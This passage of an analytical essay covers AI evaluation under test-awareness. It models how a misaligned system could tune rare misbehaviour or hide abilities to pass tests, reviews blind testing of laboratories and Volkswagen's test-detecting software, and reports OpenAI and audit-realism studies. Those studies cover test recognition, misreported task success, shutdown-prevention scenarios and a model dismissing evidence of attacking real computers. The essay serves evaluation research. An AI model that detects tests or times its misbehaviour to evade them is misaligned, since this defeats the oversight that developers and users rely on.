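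If 1% of interactions are probes, collecting 299 probes takes about 30,000 interactions, which a popular chatbot handles quickly. With a 10% chance of one probe each day, collecting the same number would take about eight years. An examiner looking for rare faults should therefore randomize by request rather than by day.

After 299 clean probes, the examiner can be fairly confident that the fault occurs less than 1% of the time, but not that it is absent. Much rarer faults can still matter when a system has millions of users. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of 1 million. By the formula, the chance is just under 10%.

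The calculation also assumes that the examiner notices every fault and that faults are as common in probes as in ordinary use. An examiner who notices only half of the faults needs 598 probes instead of 299. If faults are rarer in probes, the number can rise much further. Suppose the system with the 99% detector shows the fault 1% of the time when the detector raises no flag, and never when it does. Only one probe in 100 gets past the detector, so the fault appears in one probe in 10,000, and the examiner needs about 30,000 probes.

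### A game with 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses

A system might also adjust how often it misbehaves to the amount of testing it expects. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as a game. In the game, a company has built a coding assistant and worries that the assistant may deliberately write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no holes, after which people use the assistant 10,000 times. At the start, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to plant holes once released.

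In a naive calculation, a misaligned assistant plants a hole 1% of the time, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of planting none in 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so after a clean result the company would be almost certain that the assistant was safe.

If the assistant can recognise every test, the company gains no confidence from a clean result. A misaligned assistant behaves perfectly in all 1,000 tests and plants holes in all 10,000 uses, so the company's estimate stays at 50%. Kovařík and colleagues note that even tests the assistant recognises could establish a minimum level of capability.

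Now suppose the assistant cannot tell tests from real use at all. It has to plant holes with the same probability, p, in both. If it cares only about how many holes it plants after release, it will choose p to maximise

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × p

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the rest is the average number of holes planted after release. If p is high, the assistant will probably be caught, but if p is very low, it will plant few holes once released. Its best choice is p = 1/1,001. It then has about a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it plants about 10 holes on average instead of 10,000.

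In this version, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%, whereas the naive calculation made alignment nearly certain. Most of the benefit comes from the assistant misbehaving less often. Doubling the number of tests would halve the average number of holes to five, but the assistant would still pass about 37% of the time because the extra tests would lead it to misbehave less.

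The same arithmetic applies to a hidden skill. Suppose a system wants to use a dangerous ability after release, but the company would refuse to release a system that showed it. If the system cannot recognise tests, it has to hide the ability almost everywhere, including where it wants to use it. Repeated failure in the tests would then be some evidence of how the system will perform in ordinary use, though not proof that it lacks the ability.

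Kovařík and colleagues present these models as simple illustrations and warn against concluding that enough tests can make the harm arbitrarily small. A misaligned assistant might find ways to do damage that the company does not notice, and would then have no reason to hold back. It might also sometimes be able to tell tests from real use. They conclude that more tests may then add no information.

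### Systems that cannot remember being tested

The coding assistant could be unsure of its situation only because it did not remember taking the tests. If it could have counted all 1,000, it would have known that the next job was real. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study this kind of forgetting in general in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. Such forgetting would be hard to arrange for a human candidate, but a developer can run many identical copies of an AI system at once, or reset it to the same starting state before each task.

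Forgetting also solves the problem with holding the test on one day chosen at random from ten. If the system does not know whether the test has already happened, it faces a 10% chance of being tested on each day, including the last.

In the model that Chen and colleagues use, a misaligned system gains R points if it misbehaves in real use, loses one point if it behaves well there, and gets nothing if the examiner does not release it. The examiner runs N tests and releases the system only if it behaves well in all of them. If the system behaves well with probability g each time, its expected payoff is

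gᴺ × [R × (1 − g) − g]

and its best choice is

g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

If R = 9 and there are 10 tests, the system behaves well 82% of the time and has a 13% chance of passing. With 100 tests, it behaves well 89% of the time, but its chance of passing falls to about 1 in 100,000.

More tests make the system in this model easier to catch, but they did not in the coding game. The difference is that this system would rather not be released than always behave well, so it will behave well at most 90% of the time, however many tests it faces. The coding assistant lost nothing by behaving well, so it could become as careful as the tests required. An examiner who does not know a system's preferences therefore cannot tell whether extra tests will expose it or only make it more careful.

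The model also allows for imperfect disguises. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still expose the misaligned system if every clue it might see has at least some minimum chance of appearing in a test. The system must misbehave after at least one clue, or it would gain nothing from being released, and that clue will eventually appear in a test. The proof does not cover clues that appear only in real use, such as a login to a live bank account that no examiner could imitate. It also does not show that running enough tests is feasible.

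If a system remembers its tests, the examiner can prevent it from knowing when they have ended by choosing at random how many to run. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. The misaligned system's best plan in this model is to misbehave straight away, and it avoids being caught only if the number is 0, which happens one time in 100. But the examiner must be willing to release an untested system whenever the number is 0. An examiner who distrusts the system would be tempted to run a few tests anyway.

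Once the system expects the examiner to give in to that temptation, the students' backward reasoning works. After 99 tests, the system knows that the next task is real, and if it is misaligned it will misbehave. A perfect record up to that point is no evidence of alignment, because a misaligned system would also have behaved well while it waited. An examiner who would not have released the system untested will therefore not release it after the 99th test either. The 98th test then becomes the last one after which release is possible, and the same argument applies there. Chen and colleagues show that an examiner who cannot commit to the draw does no better by testing the system than by relying on an initial opinion of it.

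Without an upper limit, this argument has no starting point, just as the students' argument has none under a daily draw. Chen and colleagues expect the difficulty to remain, because a misaligned system would still be certain to misbehave at some stage, and the draw might require the examiner to release the system at that stage. The examiner could perhaps make the draw binding by handing the decision to a computer that nobody can overrule. Most of the problem goes away if the system forgets earlier stages, because it then cannot tell one stage from another and cannot save its misbehaviour for a particular one. In that case, even without a binding commitment, enough tests will catch nearly all misaligned systems or make the rest behave well enough that releasing them does no harm on balance.

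All of these results depend on tasks that an examiner can imitate convincingly and grade reliably. Chen and colleagues give the proof of a mathematical conjecture as an example of work that is easy to check. They suspect that the most economically valuable tasks, which may involve planning over long periods, are harder to imitate and grade.

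## What blind testing of laboratories and clinicians has shown

Examiners can test medical and forensic laboratories with samples that look like routine work and have known answers. For example, a tube of blood with a known amount of added lead looks like any other tube of blood, and the laboratory reports a number that the examiner can check. Regulators usually test laboratories openly, with labeled test samples that arrive on an announced date. In a blind test, the laboratory term for an unannounced test, the sample arrives as routine work. An examiner can send the same material both ways and measure how much the announcement affects the results.

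### The same sample sent twice

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes an early comparison of this kind, a 1977 national study of US laboratories. The laboratories received one set of declared test samples and another that resembled routine submissions. With the disguised samples, they more often missed substances that were present and more often reported substances that were absent.

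A later study of blood lead came closer to a clean experiment. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing*, sent portions of up to 72 pools of blood to as many as 42 certified laboratories, both as declared tests and disguised as patients' specimens. A result was acceptable if it fell within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was larger. The laboratories got 17.7% of the disguised samples wrong, about four times the 4.5% they got wrong when the samples were declared.

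Laboratories differed widely from the average. In the first phase, Parsons and colleagues found a statistically significant gap in 13 of 22 laboratories. Seven passed the open test but would have failed the blind one, which required 80% acceptable results. The researchers thought most of the differences were too small to matter clinically, and the typical laboratory was still right far more often than wrong on the blind test.

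### Where the extra errors come from

The usual explanation is the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to change their behaviour when they know they are being watched. For example, Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* that chemists who know which substance a test will involve can tune and clean the instruments, prepare fresh reference solutions, and give the glassware a special wash.

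One comparison roughly separates the effect of preparation from the effect of knowing about the test. New York State tested laboratories' measurements of blood acidity and gases with samples sent by scheduled mail and with samples that inspectors brought on unannounced visits. *Performance in Proficiency Testing* (Rej, 1995) reports average scores of 91.6% by mail and 87.6% during the visits. The staff knew in both cases that they were being tested, but during a visit they had no time to recalibrate the machine or replace its electrodes. The lack of preparation is therefore a likely cause of the four-point drop, though some people may work worse with an inspector in the room.

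In two decades of reviewing test records, Rej had also seen special treatment lower scores, because it takes staff out of their routine.

Some of the extra errors in a blind test have causes other than reduced effort. A declared sample enters the laboratory at the point of analysis, and staff often report the result by hand. A disguised sample also has to get through reception, labelling and the ordinary reporting system, any of which can go wrong. *Methodologies and Strategies in Laboratory Practice Research* (Hearn, 1995) describes a study of HIV tests by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which early results suggested that problems before and after the analysis, such as broken tubes and missing reports, might be more common than mistakes in the analysis itself. A lost report harms a patient as much as a careless measurement does, so these errors belong in an estimate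 of how well the laboratory serves patients, but they are weak evidence about the chemist's skill.

The HIV study also shows how much work a fair comparison can take. Staff drew two samples from each patient and sent one through the normal route. The second went to a reference laboratory, which split it, tested one part and sent another openly to the laboratory under study. Assuming an error rate of 0.5%, the planners calculated that they needed 8,000 samples for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point between the two routes.

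Inspectors don't need to disguise test samples if they check work that a laboratory has already done. New York inspectors collected leftover patient samples from more than 200 laboratories, along with the results the laboratories had reported, and had a reference laboratory repeat the measurements. For cholesterol, 88% of the routine results fell within 10% of the reference value, compared with about 85% of results in the state's declared tests. The laboratories could not have treated these samples specially, because the samples became test samples only afterwards. The declared tests had predicted routine quality well, so the blood lead result is not a general rule about laboratories.

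### Disagreement over urine drug tests

*Crisis in Drug Testing*, by Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the CDC, reported blind tests of 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics. It appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1985. The test samples were disguised as patients' urine. The best laboratory missed barbiturates in 11% of the samples that contained them, and the worst missed them in 94%. For cocaine, the range was 0% to 100%. False positives were less common for most drugs, at 0% to 6% for cocaine, but reached 66% for methadone at one laboratory.

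Three years later, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, reported on a pilot scheme with 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. The laboratories received urine samples both openly and blind, some drug-free and some with drugs added at concentrations typical of casual use. The blind samples again produced more apparent misses. But Davis and colleagues had significant difficulty running the blind tests and comparing the results with the open ones, so the pilot is weaker evidence than the blood lead study.

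In 1989, a study of 31 laboratories found them 97% accurate under blind conditions. An earlier study by the same group, *Status of drugs-of-abuse testing in urine*, had suggested one reason why others got worse results. A drug-testing laboratory reports a positive only above a concentration agreed with its clients. If an examiner adds less than that, the laboratory will correctly report a negative by its own standard, but the examiner will count it as a miss. The 1987 study therefore used concentrations the laboratories had agreed to detect. The pilot's samples had concentrations typical of casual use, so they may have had this problem. A mismatched cut-off cannot explain false alarms, though, and it would affect declared samples as much as disguised ones.

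Laboratories may also have improved. All the laboratories in the 1987 study took part in monthly testing, and even open tests can raise standards quickly. When New York introduced a test for one reproductive hormone, the average score rose from 80.1% to 91.4% in four months. The number of failing laboratories fell from 19 to 6, partly because some stopped offering the measurement.

The 1989 figure also measures something different from the blood lead study. An accuracy of 97% shows that those laboratories did good routine work, but not whether they would have done better with a warning. If they had scored 99% on declared samples, for example, their error rate on undeclared samples would have been three times as high.

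### Mock cases in Houston

Most blind studies are one-off experiments, but the Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory that works mainly for the city's police, has routinely run blind tests since 2015. Its quality division, which is separate from the sections that do the analysis, prepares and submits most of the cases. According to Hundl and colleagues, each mock case is disguised with a police incident number, a suspect whose name comes from a fake-name website, and a real Houston street address. Staff take the evidence to the police property room, where it gets the usual barcode. Analysts can see who requested the work, so the request has to appear under a police officer's name.

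Analysts rarely recognized the mock samples. Between 2015 and 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 of them and completed 901, and analysts identified 51 as tests. That count presumably excludes suspicions that analysts didn't report.

An earlier US trial had suggested that outsiders would find this harder. For *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, Peterson and Gaensslen (2001) sent ten blind cases to DNA laboratories. One laboratory recognised its case as a test, and two cases were never finished, one because of a backlog and the other because of a misunderstanding with the police. Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that a blind test would cost 7 to 50 times as much as a declared one.

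In the firearms section, examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they were fired from the same gun. The target there is one mock case a month, or about 5% of normal output. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) explains how staff make the evidence by firing guns that the police are about to destroy, guns from the laboratory's reference collection or their own guns. If a case involves more than one gun, they mark the items with ultraviolet ink, which the examiner can't see, so that a manager can later check which gun fired each one.

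In 51 cases reported by June 2021, the examiners made 570 determinations. They never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a match between items from the same gun. Of the 529 comparisons with a known answer of "same gun" or "different guns", they reported 225 (43%) as inconclusive, including 31% of the pairs from the same gun and 74% of the pairs from different guns. The published overall rate of 40.3% appears to be based on a larger total that includes fragments nobody could compare.

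The laboratory counted an inconclusive answer as satisfactory when the marks were too poor to support a decision, and staff had made some items difficult on purpose. Accepting inconclusive answers is reasonable in casework, where a false match could help to convict someone, but it makes a perfect record easier to achieve in a test of skill. Examiners correctly separated only 37 of the 143 pairs from different guns. They made no false matches among those 143, but the true false-match rate could still be around 2%, or even higher because many of the comparisons came from the same few cases. Two examiners had to agree on every conclusion, so the results measure the laboratory's procedure more than any one examiner's ability.

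A test's difficulty can matter as much as its secrecy. Making an easy test blind would remove the extra care people take when they know they are being tested, but the questions would still be easy. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) note that the main commercial firearms test, which is declared, usually has easy questions and error rates of 1% or less. In 2023 the provider sent out three bullets, all from one gun, to compare with samples from a different gun. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 19.2% of their answers, although they knew it was a test. About half of their other answers were inconclusive, according to Scurich and Albright, who argue that a test should score such answers like any others.

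Tkachenko and colleagues ran a veterinary test in which 14 laboratories knew they were being tested but were not told to look for lead. The laboratories received a description of dying calves, an image of brain tissue, and samples of liver and brain. They had to suspect lead, choose the right analysis and interpret the result, and 13 succeeded. The other suspected lead but relied on an outside laboratory, which reported 0.24 micrograms of lead per gram of liver, where the organisers had added 16. Hiding the substance made it harder to prepare specially for the test, and it also tested judgement that an ordinary chemistry test leaves out.

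### Actors in the waiting room

Researchers test clinicians blind by training people to act as patients with a particular illness. For *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care* (2015), Das, Kwan and colleagues sent 17 actors on 250 visits to 100 health-care providers in Delhi, many of whom had little or no formal medical training. The providers had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors, and they detected the actor in about 5% of visits. They managed the case correctly in 21% of visits.

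The researchers also gave 69 of the providers a written description of a case and asked what they would do. Of these, 73% ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test, the right first step, compared with 10% when an actor had come to them with the same complaint. Most of these providers evidently knew what to do but did not do it. The gap is much larger than in any of the laboratory averages. Some of it may come from the format, since a written case shows the provider which facts are relevant, while a patient who just mentions a cough does not. A real patient may also be unwilling to pay for an X-ray.

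### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars responded to emissions tests automatically, with no human effort at the time of the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official tests. The tests were run on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published schedule of speeds. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

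Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The instruments were in plain view, but the software had no way to detect them. A test needs to hide only the clues that would let something recognize it and change the result.

### What carries over to AI

The design of the blood lead study also suits AI systems. An examiner can give a system the same task once as a declared test and once as ordinary work, then compare the scores. The comparison can be better controlled than in a laboratory, because two copies of a model can start from the same state. It also exposes a developer who makes special preparations for official tests, as a laboratory with advance notice does. A disguised request, like a disguised blood sample, passes through the whole service, so a low score may be due to a search tool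 or filter rather than the model.

The size of the effect in people is not a reliable guide to its size in AI systems. People mostly vary their care and effort, and extra care can raise a chemist's score only as far as the chemist's skill allows. A laboratory that wanted to behave completely differently in tests would also need many employees to cooperate and keep quiet. Software can change its behaviour completely in response to a single clue, as Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to do. A language model might learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it. The gap for an AI system could therefore be larger than the 13 percentage points found among blood laboratories.

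Announcing a test may also shift AI scores in the opposite direction. A laboratory has every reason to do its best when it knows that a regulator is watching, so the human studies almost always concern scores that an announcement makes too high, and they provide hardly any evidence about deliberate underperformance. The laboratory literature therefore offers no real precedent for a model that does better on the disguised version of a task.

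## Building tests that look like ordinary use

The Houston laboratory disguises its mock cases by sending them through the same property room as real evidence. AI developers can start from real requests, because they keep records of what people asked their earlier models. In deployment simulation, a method that OpenAI published in June 2026, an unreleased model takes over old conversations partway through. Williams and colleagues designed the method to forecast how often a model will misbehave, and it hides very well that the model is being tested. Testing general intelligence this way would also require right answers and unfamiliar tasks, and old conversations supply few of either.

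### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Cut each conversation after the chosen message and let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind, using fixed instructions. The share of replies that show a fault is the forecast for that fault.
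5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked an older model to summarize a report and then complained that the summary was too long. Weeks after that conversation ended, a new model is given the request, the old summary and the complaint, none of which an examiner wrote. The new model then writes a shorter summary.

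Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it had behaved in real use, though they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

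OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast might be 15. The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases in which a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. An older OpenAI test, made of real prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13.

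Much of the correlation probably arises because some faults are always far more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 would have worked about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 faults, and for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, so it seems most useful when a new model differs from the old one.

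The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and ChatGPT's real one. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tests of ability face the same risk, since a model given a slightly different search tool may fail at tasks it handles well in real use.

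### What GPT-5.2 took for a test

To check whether simulated ChatGPT conversations passed as real, Williams and colleagues compared them with real ones and with six groups of conventional tests. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in every case. Separate copies of the model then read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Automated monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test (a test of conduct) and for any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might like.

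| Material | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (public, programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (public, mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
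| OpenAI-Proof QA (private, questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private, programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The last two tests are private, yet GPT-5.2 recognised them almost as reliably as the public ones, so keeping the questions secret did very little to hide that they were tests. The detector's reasoning mostly relied on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called `solution.py`. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

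This detector flagged real conversations slightly more often than simulated ones, so a flag was not evidence of a simulation. The likelihood ratio in the odds formula is 5.12/5.38, or about 0.95, compared with 18 or more for each group of conventional tests.

In this comparison, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. An unreleased model would be continuing an older model's conversations, and might detect that it had not written the earlier replies. For their own benchmark, Li and colleagues collected fresh test records from each model so that the records would reflect its own behaviour. Equal rates also show only that this detector failed. A detector that compares a real ending with a simulated one might do better, and one did when the work involved tools.

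### Simulating the tools

An examiner can resume a chat from its text alone, but resuming a coding agent's session also requires files, programs and network services that respond as they did originally. Rebuilding all of these is often impractical, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the examiner is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses.

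Researchers tested a tool-simulating model on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. A detector based on GPT-5.4 was given the start of a record with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time, while a perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, so that a repeated command could get the same response. They also gave it a copy of the code from that time in which it could run commands, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the detector picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time.

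GPT-5.4 could only guess whether the imitation was real, but the model being tested was the newer GPT-5.5, which might notice clues that GPT-5.4 missed. The original record is also less useful when the new model approaches the task very differently from the old one, as a much more capable model often would.

Simulated work can also go too smoothly. In a reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post about the study, a commenter suggests that models tend to mention testing when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, both of which also happen in real use. The commenter uses this to explain why simulated conversations without simulated tools contained fewer such remarks than real ones.

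### Finding the right answers

Deployment simulation measures how often a model commits certain faults when it handles ordinary requests. A grader can often spot these faults without being able to do the task. For example, if a response includes a claim that the model searched the web, the grader only has to check whether the record contains a search. OpenAI suggests that the method could simulate any property of a deployed model, but to measure ability, the grader must be able to tell whether an answer is right. Users often ask questions because they do not know the answers, and a grading model may be no better at answering them than the model it grades.

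The rest of the old conversation is a poor standard for grading a new model. *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that once the new model gives a different first answer, the user's recorded response is a reply to something the new model didn't say. Suppose the old model overlooked a mistake in a user's budget and the new one catches it. The recorded user goes on discussing the wrong total, and a grader who follows the record will penalise the better model. Williams and colleagues avoid this by stopping after one reply. But a test of general intelligence that stopped there would not measure how well a system learns from correction, which Ng's call-centre test was designed to include.

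An examiner could choose requests with checkable results, such as a calculation or a program that must pass certain tests. For other work, the examiner could use outside specialists, whom OpenAI already has try its models on real tasks from their fields. A specialist could take a finished job from a private file, submit it as though it were still open, and compare the answer with what turned out to be right. The developer would not have seen the task, and the request would look like ordinary work because it came from a real job. As with the Houston mock cases, the main expense would be skilled people's time.

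Most old conversations are also too easy. Suppose two systems both handle 95% of easy requests, but one solves 80% of hard requests and the other only 20%. If 2% of requests are hard, their overall scores are 94.7% and 93.5%, which almost hides a large difference in ability. Designers of a capability test should therefore choose hard requests, even though the score will then not estimate how well the system serves its typical user.

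### A machine among people

*Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) proposes a community-based intelligence test that is hidden from its human judges. An examiner introduces an AI system into an online community, such as a group of mathematicians, much as a new human member would join, without telling its members that it is an AI or that they are part of a test. The system works and talks with them for as long as the examiner thinks necessary, perhaps a couple of years for mathematicians. The examiner then reveals the test and finds out whether anyone had recognised the machine.

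If several people joined at the same time as the system, the examiner can ask members which newcomer was the computer. If the system joined alone, Pantsar suggests asking members to rate the intelligence of several participants, because a direct question about one of them would arouse suspicion. Members of the community would not expect a machine, unlike judges in ordinary Turing tests, who know that one is present and often mistake people for machines.

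Pantsar objects to the Turing test mainly because it rewards deception. The community test still requires some deception, such as a human-sounding name and an email address, but the system has to contribute to mathematics rather than imitate a person. Pantsar therefore wants developers to build the system without this test in mind, which is similar to the condition that made Armstrong's rat-tracker convincing.

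The community supplies real problems and people who can judge the answers, so the test addresses two difficulties with replaying old conversations. But a member who posts little and agrees with everyone might also go unnoticed for two years, so asking members to rate contributions would be more informative than asking whether they spotted the machine. Pantsar intends the test to measure intelligence in a particular field, so success among mathematicians would not show that the system could run a warehouse. Nobody has run the test, and Pantsar thinks examiners must first settle the ethical questions it raises.

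### Why unfamiliar tasks look like tests

A test of general intelligence needs unfamiliar tasks. But a task is usually unfamiliar because people seldom ask for it, which also makes the request suspicious. For example, users do not normally ask an office assistant to work out the rules of an unexplained game with coloured squares.

Suppose a certain kind of puzzle makes up 1% of tests but only one in a million ordinary requests. The likelihood ratio is 10,000, so if 1% of all interactions are tests, about 99% of those containing the puzzle are tests. Casual spelling and a plausible story would do little to disguise such a test, because a system could still recognize it from the puzzle.

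In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. They built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran two kinds of task in it. With everyday tasks from their own institute's work, most models did worse than chance at telling the imitation from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model tested judged the imitation more test-like than real use.

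Better materials have similar limits. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied tests in which one model plays the user and the tools. They measured how often a judge, shown a test and a real session side by side, mistook the test for the real session. Supplying real instructions, tools and code raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% for programming tasks that tempted the tested model to cheat. The same materials left the rate near zero for a scenario in which the tested model could prevent its own shutdown. Rewriting that scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it only to 19.3%.

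Realistic wording helped even less with whole conversations. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a generator of human-sounding messages raised the rate for opening messages from 23% to 47%, nearly matching real messages, but did not improve the rate for complete conversations. The judge still detected the harmful subject matter and a story that unfolded too neatly.

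Making a test more realistic can also make it less useful as a test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each of the examiner's moves and suggest how to make it more lifelike. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate at which tests passed for real use rose from 10% to 26%. With two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it reached only 7% and 6%. The tests also drifted from what they were supposed to examine, most of all with GPT-5.5, which kept the test's purpose in view in only 9% of its criticisms. Tests that kept to their purpose still became more realistic, so the two goals do not always conflict.

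All four studies tested conduct, and many of their scenarios were suspicious because they were harmful or dramatic. A strange but harmless puzzle might arouse less suspicion. But the calculation above depends only on how rare a task is in ordinary use, so an examiner should expect some of the same difficulty when testing ability.

### Partial answers to the conflict

Although each kind of odd request is rare, odd requests as a group may be fairly common. Suppose every test, and 1% of ordinary requests, are of a kind the system has rarely seen. A test is then only 100 times as likely as an ordinary request to be odd. If one interaction in 1,000 is a test, an odd request has about a 9% chance of being one. An examiner can exploit this by choosing rare but real tasks, such as cataloguing a collection of bus tickets under a club's own rules. Souly and colleagues make the related point that if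 the same tasks appear in tests and in real use, they will arouse the same suspicion in both, and the test can still represent real behaviour.

To pass as ordinary use, the examiner's odd tasks must be odd in the same ways as users' tasks, which rules out most invented puzzles. Real requests may also be less novel than they look. The users whose conversations OpenAI replayed had allowed it to use their data to improve its models, so it could have trained on their odd requests too. Events after a model's training provide newer problems. When a government changes a tax form, many people may ask a chatbot about it in the same week, though the new form may differ only modestly from the old one.

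Tests made by slightly changing real requests look more like ordinary use. An examiner might keep a user's messy spreadsheet but change the figures and add a constraint. A memorised answer will no longer work, but the test still covers the same kind of task, as do the new arithmetic problems in GSM1k. *LURE* describes a way to make a larger change by replaying a realistic session of an agent's work and appending the test request, so that the strange task follows an hour of ordinary work. Real users also change the subject, but an examiner who always does so at the end of a session gives the system a new way to recognise a test.

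Outside testers can hide a test's timing and purpose from the developer as well as the system, but they lack private conversations to replay. Some use WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates 95% of the time. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

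WildChat is much less suitable for testing ability. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Predictions were far worse for faults connected with long, tool-based work, which includes many of the hardest tasks. Developers can also train on WildChat because it is public, so an outside tester who wants hidden content has to collect new conversations and keep them private.

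Researchers can avoid staging a test by examining work that has already been done, as the New York inspectors did with leftover blood samples. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 real coding sessions, in which the agents had no test to recognise, and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. The same approach could measure skill wherever the outcome of the work is known, but only on tasks that users happened to bring.

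### Privacy and rare events

Replaying conversations puts private material to a new use. OpenAI automatically removed names and other identifying details, reported only totals, and used conversations only from people who had permitted it. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect users, but they remove much of the demanding professional work that a capability test would need.

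Sampling also misses rare events. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately choosing conversations that make a fault more likely, then correcting the estimate for that choice. Choosing conversations this way still cannot reveal a skill that none of the old conversations calls for. If no user ever asked for help designing a pathogen, replaying old conversations would not show whether the model could do it. The examiner would have to write that request and accept that it may look like a test.

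### Consent and deception

An experiment at the University of Zurich resembled the first two stages of Pantsar's test, although it measured persuasion. Over about four months, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The members did not know, and critics objected to the lack of informed consent. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

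Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the researchers answered that an ethics committee had approved the work and that it could help communities protect themselves against malicious uses of AI. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university said the results would not be published. A system that contributed proofs to a mathematics forum would probably do less harm than one that tried to change people's minds. But the people who worked with it would still have spent months working with someone who did not exist, and they might trust later newcomers less.

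Another objection is that these tests deceive the AI system. It is unsettled whether AI systems have interests, and so whether a lie can wrong them, but the deception causes a practical problem either way. A developer who often disguises tests as real work gives the system a reason to doubt that real work is real. Mythos 5 dismissed strong evidence that it was attacking real computers, and a system with long experience of convincing fakes would have more reason to do the same. But giving up realistic tests would also be dangerous, because Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct that serious.

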